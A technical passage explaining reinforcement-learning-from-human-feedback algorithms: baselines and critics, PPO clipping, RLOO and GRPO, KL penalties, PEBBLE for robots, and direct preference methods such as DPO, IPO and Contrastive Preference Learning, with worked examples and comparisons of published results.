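| Weights without a cap | 32.5% |
| Cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Cap of 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token | 34.8% |

The same numerical mismatch changes the weight of an improbable token much more than the weight of a near-certain one. A low fixed cap therefore mainly affects improbable tokens, and in this experiment it did far more harm than leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

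Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average score under the generating program's probabilities. In the two-action example that average is 0.1, so the scores become 0.4 and −0.6, and a constant reward again produces no update on average. The method has to record the probabilities of the generating program's most likely tokens. In their experiments, recording 128 at each position added less than 1% to the running time. With a generating program that stored some of its numbers in only four bits, their 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for capped weights. When the generating program's parameters were up to 64 updates old, combining the two corrections worked best.

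## Optimising the policy against the learned reward

Policy gradient estimates are noisy even when generation and training use the same probabilities. A 300-token response involves 300 random draws, but the reward model gives the whole response a single score.

Suppose an easy prompt has a good answer that scores 8 and a poor one that scores 7, while a hard prompt has a good answer that scores 2 and a poor one that scores 1. The plain policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by the answer's score. All four scores are positive, so each update raises the probability of the answer sampled, and the poor answer to the easy prompt gets 3.5 times the weight of the good answer to the hard one. These errors cancel over enough samples, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of other answers to the same prompt, but every sample takes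 computing time.

### Baselines, advantages and the critic

As in the two-action example earlier, subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. The simplest baseline is the average of all recent scores. The four example scores average 4.5, and subtracting that leaves 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5, so the good answer to the hard prompt now counts as bad. A separate baseline for each prompt works better. Subtracting 7.5 from the first pair and 1.5 from the second gives each good answer 0.5 and each poor one −0.5.

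The quantity that the algorithm wants is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the current policy can expect from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect after taking action $a$ there. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the policy's average.

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it. The critic also lets the algorithm estimate an action's advantage before the attempt ends. If the critic predicts a final score of 3 for a half-written answer and 4 once the next sentence is added, that sentence gets an advantage of 1. This estimate is less noisy than the final score, but errors in the critic's predictions carry over into it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls the trade-off between noise and critic error. With $\lambda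 = 0$, GAE uses the reward from one step and the critic's prediction for the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses all the rewards that followed.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the task. The PPO runs in *PEBBLE* used 0.92 for simulated robots. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the reward it reached fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so its gradients are fairly steady and the critic's errors hurt learning more than its noise reduction helps.

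### Trust regions and PPO

Generating behaviour takes a lot of time and computation, and taking several gradient steps on each batch reduces the number of batches needed. After the first step, however, the batch comes from an older policy than the one being trained. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on the same data often cause destructively large changes to the policy.

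TRPO, which trained the robots in 2017, prevents this with a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy's probabilities may move from the old one's in one update. Enforcing the limit takes a complicated calculation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with a simpler formula. For each action it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old one, and maximises the average of

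$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20, and the token has an advantage of 2. If training has raised the probability to 0.22, the ratio is 1.1 and the formula gives 2.2, and raising the probability further would increase this value. At 0.30, the ratio is 1.5, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 2.4. The formula takes the smaller term, which stays at 2.4 if the probability rises further, so the gradient is zero.

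Suppose the advantage is −2, but the probability has risen to 0.30 because of updates meant for other tokens. The terms are −3.0 and −2.4, the smaller is −3.0, and its gradient pushes the probability back down. PPO therefore removes the gradient for large moves in the desired direction but always keeps the gradient that corrects a move in the wrong one. Updates for other tokens can still carry a probability past the edge, so PPO does not strictly limit how far the policy moves.

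Schulman and colleagues tested several versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version with a penalty for moving away from the old policy scored 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, because its policy on the Half-Cheetah task did far worse than a random one. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, had the higher final score in 28.

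Clipping matters much less for language models. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, and Lambert reports that one to four steps per batch is common. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm.

PPO's clipping can even hinder learning. A token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96 before clipping removes the gradient, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as the start of a key reasoning step.

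### RLOO and GRPO: a baseline without a critic

For a language model, the critic is usually another network about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model typically scores only the last. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for leaving the critic out. The policy can instead answer the same prompt several times, with each answer's baseline computed from the scores of the others.

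REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score the average of the others. Because a response's own score is not part of its baseline, the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also keeps PPO's clipped ratio. For four responses with an average score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, the advantages are:

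| Response | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Both algorithms make D more probable and A and B less so. They also cancel the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's rewards. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, its advantages would be three quarters of RLOO's, and a change in the learning rate would make up the difference.

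Dividing by the standard deviation matters when the scores are close together. If they were 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.3, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO would then update the policy as strongly on four nearly equal responses as on four very different ones. With a learned reward, differences of a tenth of a point may be only noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert points out a drawback when a program checks the answers. A problem that the model solves once in many attempts also has a low standard deviation, so dropping the division weakens the updates from it, even though it may be the problem most worth learning from.

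*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and took one gradient step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clipping in its own algorithm had no effect.

### Robots: when the reward changes during training

PPO can handle a changing reward model because it uses only fresh experience. The version that Lee and colleagues tested discards its stored experience after each round of policy updates, so old rewards don't accumulate. However, the robot needs far more experience to learn, and the policy improves more slowly between rounds of questions.

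Soft actor-critic reuses each stored step many times during learning. Its critic learns to predict the reward stored with a step plus the value of the next state. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.9 to a step in which the robot lunged forward, and the current model, trained on more comparisons, gives it 0.2. The critic would still learn from the stored 0.9, so the policy would keep making the robot lunge.

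*PEBBLE* solves this by rescoring all stored experience with the newest reward model after every round of comparisons. The record of what the robot did and what happened next is still accurate, so the old experience stays useful once its rewards are updated. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, a round came every 20,000 time steps, with 140 comparisons per round in the largest test.

The PEBBLE paper tested its method with a perfect simulated judge on the Cheetah, the Walker and a four-legged robot, averaging ten runs of each. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

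Reusing experience explains only part of this advantage. PEBBLE also explored before the first question, and adding the same exploration to PrefPPO improved it on two of the three robots. But on the four-legged robot, rescoring improved PEBBLE's results considerably even without exploration. PEBBLE also led in the B-Pref benchmark, where both methods explored first, which also suggests that its advantage doesn't come from exploration alone.

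Robot arm tasks needed many more labels. PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained with the true reward on all six tasks, but it used 2,500 to 10,000 labels on four of them and up to 50,000 on the other two. A person who took three to five seconds per comparison, as the contractors did in 2017, would need 42 to 69 hours to provide 50,000 labels.

The Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons judged by the researchers themselves, down from 900 in 2017. In another test, the Walker earned the highest possible score from its handwritten reward while walking on one leg. It learned to use both legs from 200 human comparisons.

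Fresh data also helps language models. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy. The results were similar early in training, but training on fresh answers worked clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from its starting point.

### The penalised objective for language models

Ahmadian and colleagues note that maximising the reward alone makes a language model's text less coherent. The usual objective therefore subtracts the KL penalty introduced earlier:

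$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\hat r$ the learned reward. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

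$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric: the penalty is large if the policy often writes text that the reference model gives almost no probability, and much smaller if the policy stops writing something that the reference model would have written. A policy can therefore lose variety and incur only a small penalty.

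Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the training program estimates the divergence from the responses it samples. The plain estimate is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. GRPO uses a different one, $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$. For a choice between two tokens, they compare as follows:

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log ratio | GRPO's estimate |
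|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.584 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Both average to the true divergence, 0.193, but the log ratio can be negative for a single token, while GRPO's estimate never is.

### One training step

With RLOO and four responses per prompt, a step runs like this:

1. **Prompt.** The program draws a prompt from its collection.
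2. **Response.** The policy writes four responses, and the program records the log-probability of every token.
3. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished response and gives it one number.
4. **Penalty.** The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens. The program subtracts them from the policy's, adds up the differences over the response and multiplies the total by $\beta$.
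5. **Advantage.** The program subtracts the penalty from the score, then compares each result with the average of the other three.
6. **Update.** Backpropagation finds the direction that makes each response more probable. The program multiplies each direction by the response's advantage, averages over many prompts and moves the parameters a small distance.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the four responses from the earlier table might come out like this:

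| Response | Score | Log ratio | Penalty | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.37 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.90 |
| D | 6 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.23 |

Response D has by far the highest score, but the policy now learns most from C. Small changes in token probabilities can add up to a large log ratio in a long response. For example, a log ratio of 40 over 200 tokens takes an average increase of only 22% in the probability of each token.

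PPO subtracts each token's share of the penalty from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. GRPO subtracts the penalty in the objective rather than in the reward, which keeps it out of the advantages.

### Results, and the algorithms in use

The early successes all used PPO with a learned reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had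 175 billion parameters.

By 2026 developers can choose from several algorithms. PPO is still a common baseline for new methods, *Aligning to What?* (2025) used RLOO, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model with GRPO (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO leaves out the critic but, like PPO, needs a reward model when it is used with preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) covers all three algorithms, but its remark that GRPO needs no estimated reward model is misleading.

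Lambert's textbook also describes two newer algorithms that address the problem of rare tokens. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the ratio but keeps a gradient for every token. Their developers work on very large mixture-of-experts models, where single-token ratios are unstable, and there is less evidence that smaller models benefit. Lambert adds that KL penalties have become less common with the move to rewards that a program can check, and that many developers of reasoning models turn them off.

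Ahmadian and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, giving each algorithm that needs a reward model the same one. They trained Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, to write summaries, and trained both Pythia and Llama, with 7 billion, to hold conversations. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference texts, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
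|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that PPO is the wrong algorithm for optimising a policy against a learned reward, but their evidence is weaker than their table suggests. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote conversational answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which looks more like a run that went wrong than a fair test of PPO. No people judged the outputs, either. The result does show that PPO is hard to set up and that a much simpler algorithm can do well.

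*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a new method that learns the value of each token, on the same kinds of task. The new method was competitive using PPO's default settings. Neither experiment included GRPO.

### Problems during training, and how to spot them in the logs

A training program records metrics as it runs, including the average reward, the divergence from the reference policy, response length and gradient size. Most problems first become visible in these records.

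#### One score for a long response

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If an answer contains one false sentence and scores badly, the update makes its true sentences less probable as well. The true sentences also turn up in answers that score well, so the errors average out, but more slowly for longer responses. In the logs, the reward rises slowly while the gradient varies widely from step to step.

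PPO's critic can in principle identify a false sentence within a response. Ahmadian and colleagues found no benefit from treating tokens separately, but their conversational answers were mostly shorter than 65 tokens. If the critic's predictions are no more accurate than a constant guess, its advantage estimates are no better than those from a simple average.

A more direct remedy is a reward model that scores each step of the response. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end after it.

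#### Length

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so a token has a weight of 1/4 in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token response. Long bad answers therefore get a weaker correction per token than short bad ones, and the policy may learn to write longer responses when it is wrong. A rise in length among the low-scoring responses is a sign of this bias. Weighting all tokens in the batch equally removes it.

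Programs also cut off responses at a maximum length, and a reward model may give an unfinished answer an unpredictable score. If more and more responses reach the limit, Lambert proposes scoring only finished responses and giving the others a fixed penalty.

#### Learning rate and penalty

The distance from the old policy measures the size of each update and depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps per batch. The distance from the reference policy measures how far training has moved the policy in total, and it depends mainly on $\beta$.

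| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The distance from the reference jumps and the reward collapses within a few steps | The learning rate is too high |
| The reward and the distance both stay flat | The learning rate is too low, or $\beta$ is too high |
| The distance keeps growing and never levels off | $\beta$ is too low |
| PPO clips a large share of the tokens | The updates are too large, or there are too many per batch |
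| Scores within each group are almost equal | The reward model sees little difference, and GRPO may be amplifying noise |

These are rules of thumb, since different faults can produce the same curve. No single value of $\beta$ works well in every case, because the scale of a learned reward depends on how consistent the judges were. If a new reward model gives scores twice as far apart, the same $\beta$ has half the effect. Early programs adjusted $\beta$ automatically to hold the distance near a target, but Lambert reports that most now keep it fixed.

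Some algorithms are less sensitive to poor settings than others. When Ahmadian and colleagues raised $\beta$ in steps from 0.25 to 1, fine-tuning on the best response earned less reward than RLOO and moved the policy further from the reference. Adding strong random noise to the rewards also harmed this method much more than RLOO, because noise can easily change which response ranks highest.

#### Differences between runs

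You can't tell from a single run how much its result depends on the random seed, even if its curves are smooth. *PEBBLE* uses ten runs per task, which is practical with small robots but would take a great deal of compute with large language models, so small differences between algorithms deserve some suspicion there.

#### Memory

PPO needs up to four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. RLOO removes only the critic and still needs the other three, although *Aligning to What?* says it needs two fewer models than PPO.

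The critic takes more memory than the reward model or the reference model because it is being trained and they are not. If each model has 7 billion parameters, a parameter in training takes 16 bytes (for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's records) and a frozen one takes 2, then PPO needs about 252 gigabytes before it stores any text. RLOO, which has no critic, needs about 140. A shortage of memory can crash the run or, less obviously, make the gradient noisier because the developer has to use smaller batches.

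## Fitting the policy to comparisons without a reward model

RLOO and GRPO need no critic, but they still need a reward model to score each response. Direct preference methods need neither. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the best-known one, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the objective in the previous section, which is the learned reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

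### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

For any reward $r$, a formula gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi_r$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) rewrites the objective using a single KL divergence, which shows why no policy does better. For one prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ is $\pi_r$.

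Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives the first answer a probability of 0.731 and the second 0.269.

With a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets round this by using the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

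$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the two-answer example, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and $\log Z$ is 0.62, which returns the rewards 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that the training program can compute from the policy and the reference alone:

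$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss from earlier with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent every reward the Bradley-Terry model can fit, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

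Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has −1. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred response, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3, so the policy predicts the judge's choice with a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of $0.1 \times (1 - 0.574) = 0.043$. The weight is larger for pairs the policy ranks wrongly than for pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model to produce degenerate text.

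Under the earlier memory assumptions, a DPO run with 7-billion-parameter models needs about 126 gigabytes, a tenth less than RLOO. It saves more time than memory, because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

### What the derivation assumes

Zhang and Ying point out in *Sign-SZPO* that methods like DPO depend on an explicit formula for the best policy. That formula holds for a KL-regularised objective when there is only one decision or when the result of each action is certain. It therefore applies to language models, where adding a token to a text always has the same result, but not to a robot that sometimes slips. For the robot, the formula would make lucky trajectories more probable than unlucky ones, which no choice of actions can do. Two clips that start in different situations also have different normalising terms, which don't cancel.

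The derivation also assumes Bradley-Terry choices, but this is no disadvantage compared with the two-stage method. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that both methods have the same best policy even when the judges' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite.

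Like policy gradient methods, DPO requires a differentiable policy, because each update uses the gradient of a response's log-probability. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't help with training a decision tree or a rule-based program.

### The 2023 results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, a small model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both algorithms optimise the same objective, so this is evidence that DPO optimises it better.

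For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, though two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

In the dialogue test, a publicly available PPO model did no better than the untuned base model, so Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it.

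### Robots: log-probability as a measure of regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps by changing the assumption about the judge. They assume that people judge a clip by regret, as in the model of Knox and colleagues. The total advantage of the actions in a clip, measured against the best policy, is regret with the sign reversed. If the objective also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, the best policy satisfies

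$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of that reward. The log-probability of each action can therefore replace its advantage, and the policy's prediction for a pair of clips becomes

$$P(\text{clip}^+ \succ \text{clip}^-) = \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right).$$

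The two clips can start in different states, and the environment can be random, because the advantage measures each action against what was possible in the state where it was taken. DPO is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start in the same state.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums, so a policy could make both clips less likely without penalty. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and the log-probabilities add up to −20 for the preferred clip and −25 for the other. The predicted preference is 0.622, and it would be the same at −60 and −65. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.14 in the first case and 2.81 in the second, which discourages the policy from moving away from the recorded behaviour.

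Contrastive Preference Learning tested its method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward and then trains a policy on the same recordings. With one comparison for every two clips, the new method did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions, and about equally well when it received camera images. With images, it trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL. The labels came from a program that judged clips by regret, exactly as the method assumes the judge does.

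An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, do without any formula linking preferences to rewards or regret. Their method, DPPO (no relation to PPO), measures how far the policy's actions are from those in a clip:

$$d(\pi, \text{clip}) = \text{average over steps of}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert$$

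Training brings the policy closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one, and a factor like $\lambda$ keeps it from drifting away from both. Since people labelled only 100 to 500 pairs per task, a separate network first learns to predict their choices and then labels many more pairs. This network compares whole clips and gives no reward for single steps. A weakness of measuring distance is that the policy imitates the actions in a preferred clip even if it was preferred only because the robot began it upright.

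Both teams tested their methods on recorded data for two walking robots, with human labels from the same source, and compared them with Preference Transformer, a two-stage method. On the scale they used, 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Recorded data | Contrastive Preference Learning | DPPO | Preference Transformer, per Hejna | Preference Transformer, per An |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 109.2 | 108.6 | 110.2 | 109.8 |
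| Walker, from a policy in training | 48.3 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 43.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 109.1 | 107.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| Hopper, from a policy in training | 72.4 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.7 |
| Average | 84.8 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 70.2 |

The two direct methods scored almost the same, but the two teams' figures for Preference Transformer differ by 18 points on average. Whether direct training beats two-stage training here depends on which team's baseline is right. In An and colleagues' runs, Preference Transformer's scores varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 39.8 in one case.

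An and colleagues' best evidence comes from a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that manipulates a pen. DPPO averaged 75.7, compared with 48.0 for the better version of Preference Transformer and 52.6 for the better of two algorithms trained on the true reward. They suspect that learning a value function becomes too hard with so many possible actions. They also tried DPPO on a language model, where its win rate with human judges was 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for PPO. That difference is too small to mean much in a preliminary test.

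### Preferred responses can lose probability

DPO also has the problem that $\lambda$ addresses. In the worked example, log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss as +2 and −1, but would mean the policy was only 37% as likely as the reference to write the response the judge preferred. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. The reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and never writes a third. A judge prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises DPO's loss, because it never writes the second. The KL penalty would stop PPO from producing this policy. The case is artificial, because real language models give no response a probability of exactly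 zero. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though no comparison included it.

Several teams have seen the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall during DPO training. In a constructed example, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) traces this to errors in estimating the quality of responses outside the data. If the policy greatly overestimates an unseen response, it gives that response more probability and the others less. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, Regularized Preference Optimization, which combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. *Correcting the Mythos* found that this combination fails on the same example, and proposes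 a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

### One-sided labels and IPO

A dataset usually has one label for each pair, so the observed preference is 100% to 0% even if only 80% of people would prefer the chosen response. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a preference of 100% only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses widens, and is lowest when the policy never writes the rejected response, whatever the value of $\beta$.

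A reward model is trained on the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it usually underfits them, partly because developers regularise it. Its rewards therefore stay finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO loses this unintended protection because it trains no separate reward model, though stopping training early restores some of it.

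Their own solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which rise by 2.3 when a win probability goes from 99% to 99.9% and by only 0.4 when it goes from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the probability itself, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. This leads to a squared loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

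With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for the gap between the log-ratios is 5. The gap in the worked example is 3, so IPO would widen it, but IPO would narrow a gap larger than 5. If there are only two responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, IPO gives the preferred one a probability of 0.993 with $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.622 with $\tau = 1$. With DPO, that probability goes to 1 in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference with three and four possible actions, but they didn't test language models.

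*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, because its target is fixed, IPO can reach zero loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round. If the reference gives the rejected response 3,000 times the probability of the preferred one, a target gap of 5 reduces this to about 20 times, and training stops there. IPO also does not solve the problem of falling probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities and not the probability of either.

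### Fixed data go stale

DPO usually learns from comparisons collected before training, often between responses from another model. As the policy changes, fewer of these comparisons include responses it would now generate.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a public dataset of responses rated for safety and helpfulness. The model had already been trained on different data to follow instructions. DPO raised its share of safe answers only from 41.6% to 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset before DPO raised the result to 71.8%. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs of two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. But the last step cut the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because the model could no longer learn from those pairs which of two safe answers was more useful.

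The remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge or a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Xu and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with the latest model in each round. After three rounds, safety reached 99.9%, similar to PPO's 99.5%, but helpfulness stayed near −3, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

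Using fresh comparisons also changes which policy IPO finds. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on responses from the current policy is equivalent to using self-play to search for the unbeaten policy that Colaço Carr and colleagues look for when preferences are cyclic.

### Does a separate reward model do better?

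Most comparisons between DPO and PPO change two things at once, because PPO uses a separate reward model and also trains on responses newly sampled from the policy. Iterative DPO with a reward model as judge does both, so it is direct only in that its update rule does not use a reward.

Xu and colleagues compared all three. A reward model that had played no part in training scored the dialogue, and the last column gives the share of programming-contest problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved with ten submissions each:

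| Training | Dialogue score | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers directly, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. The gap in the contest result is larger but less relevant, because PPO's reward there came from running the code on tests, not from a learned model. DPO also scored zero and its output was full of meaningless code, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method.

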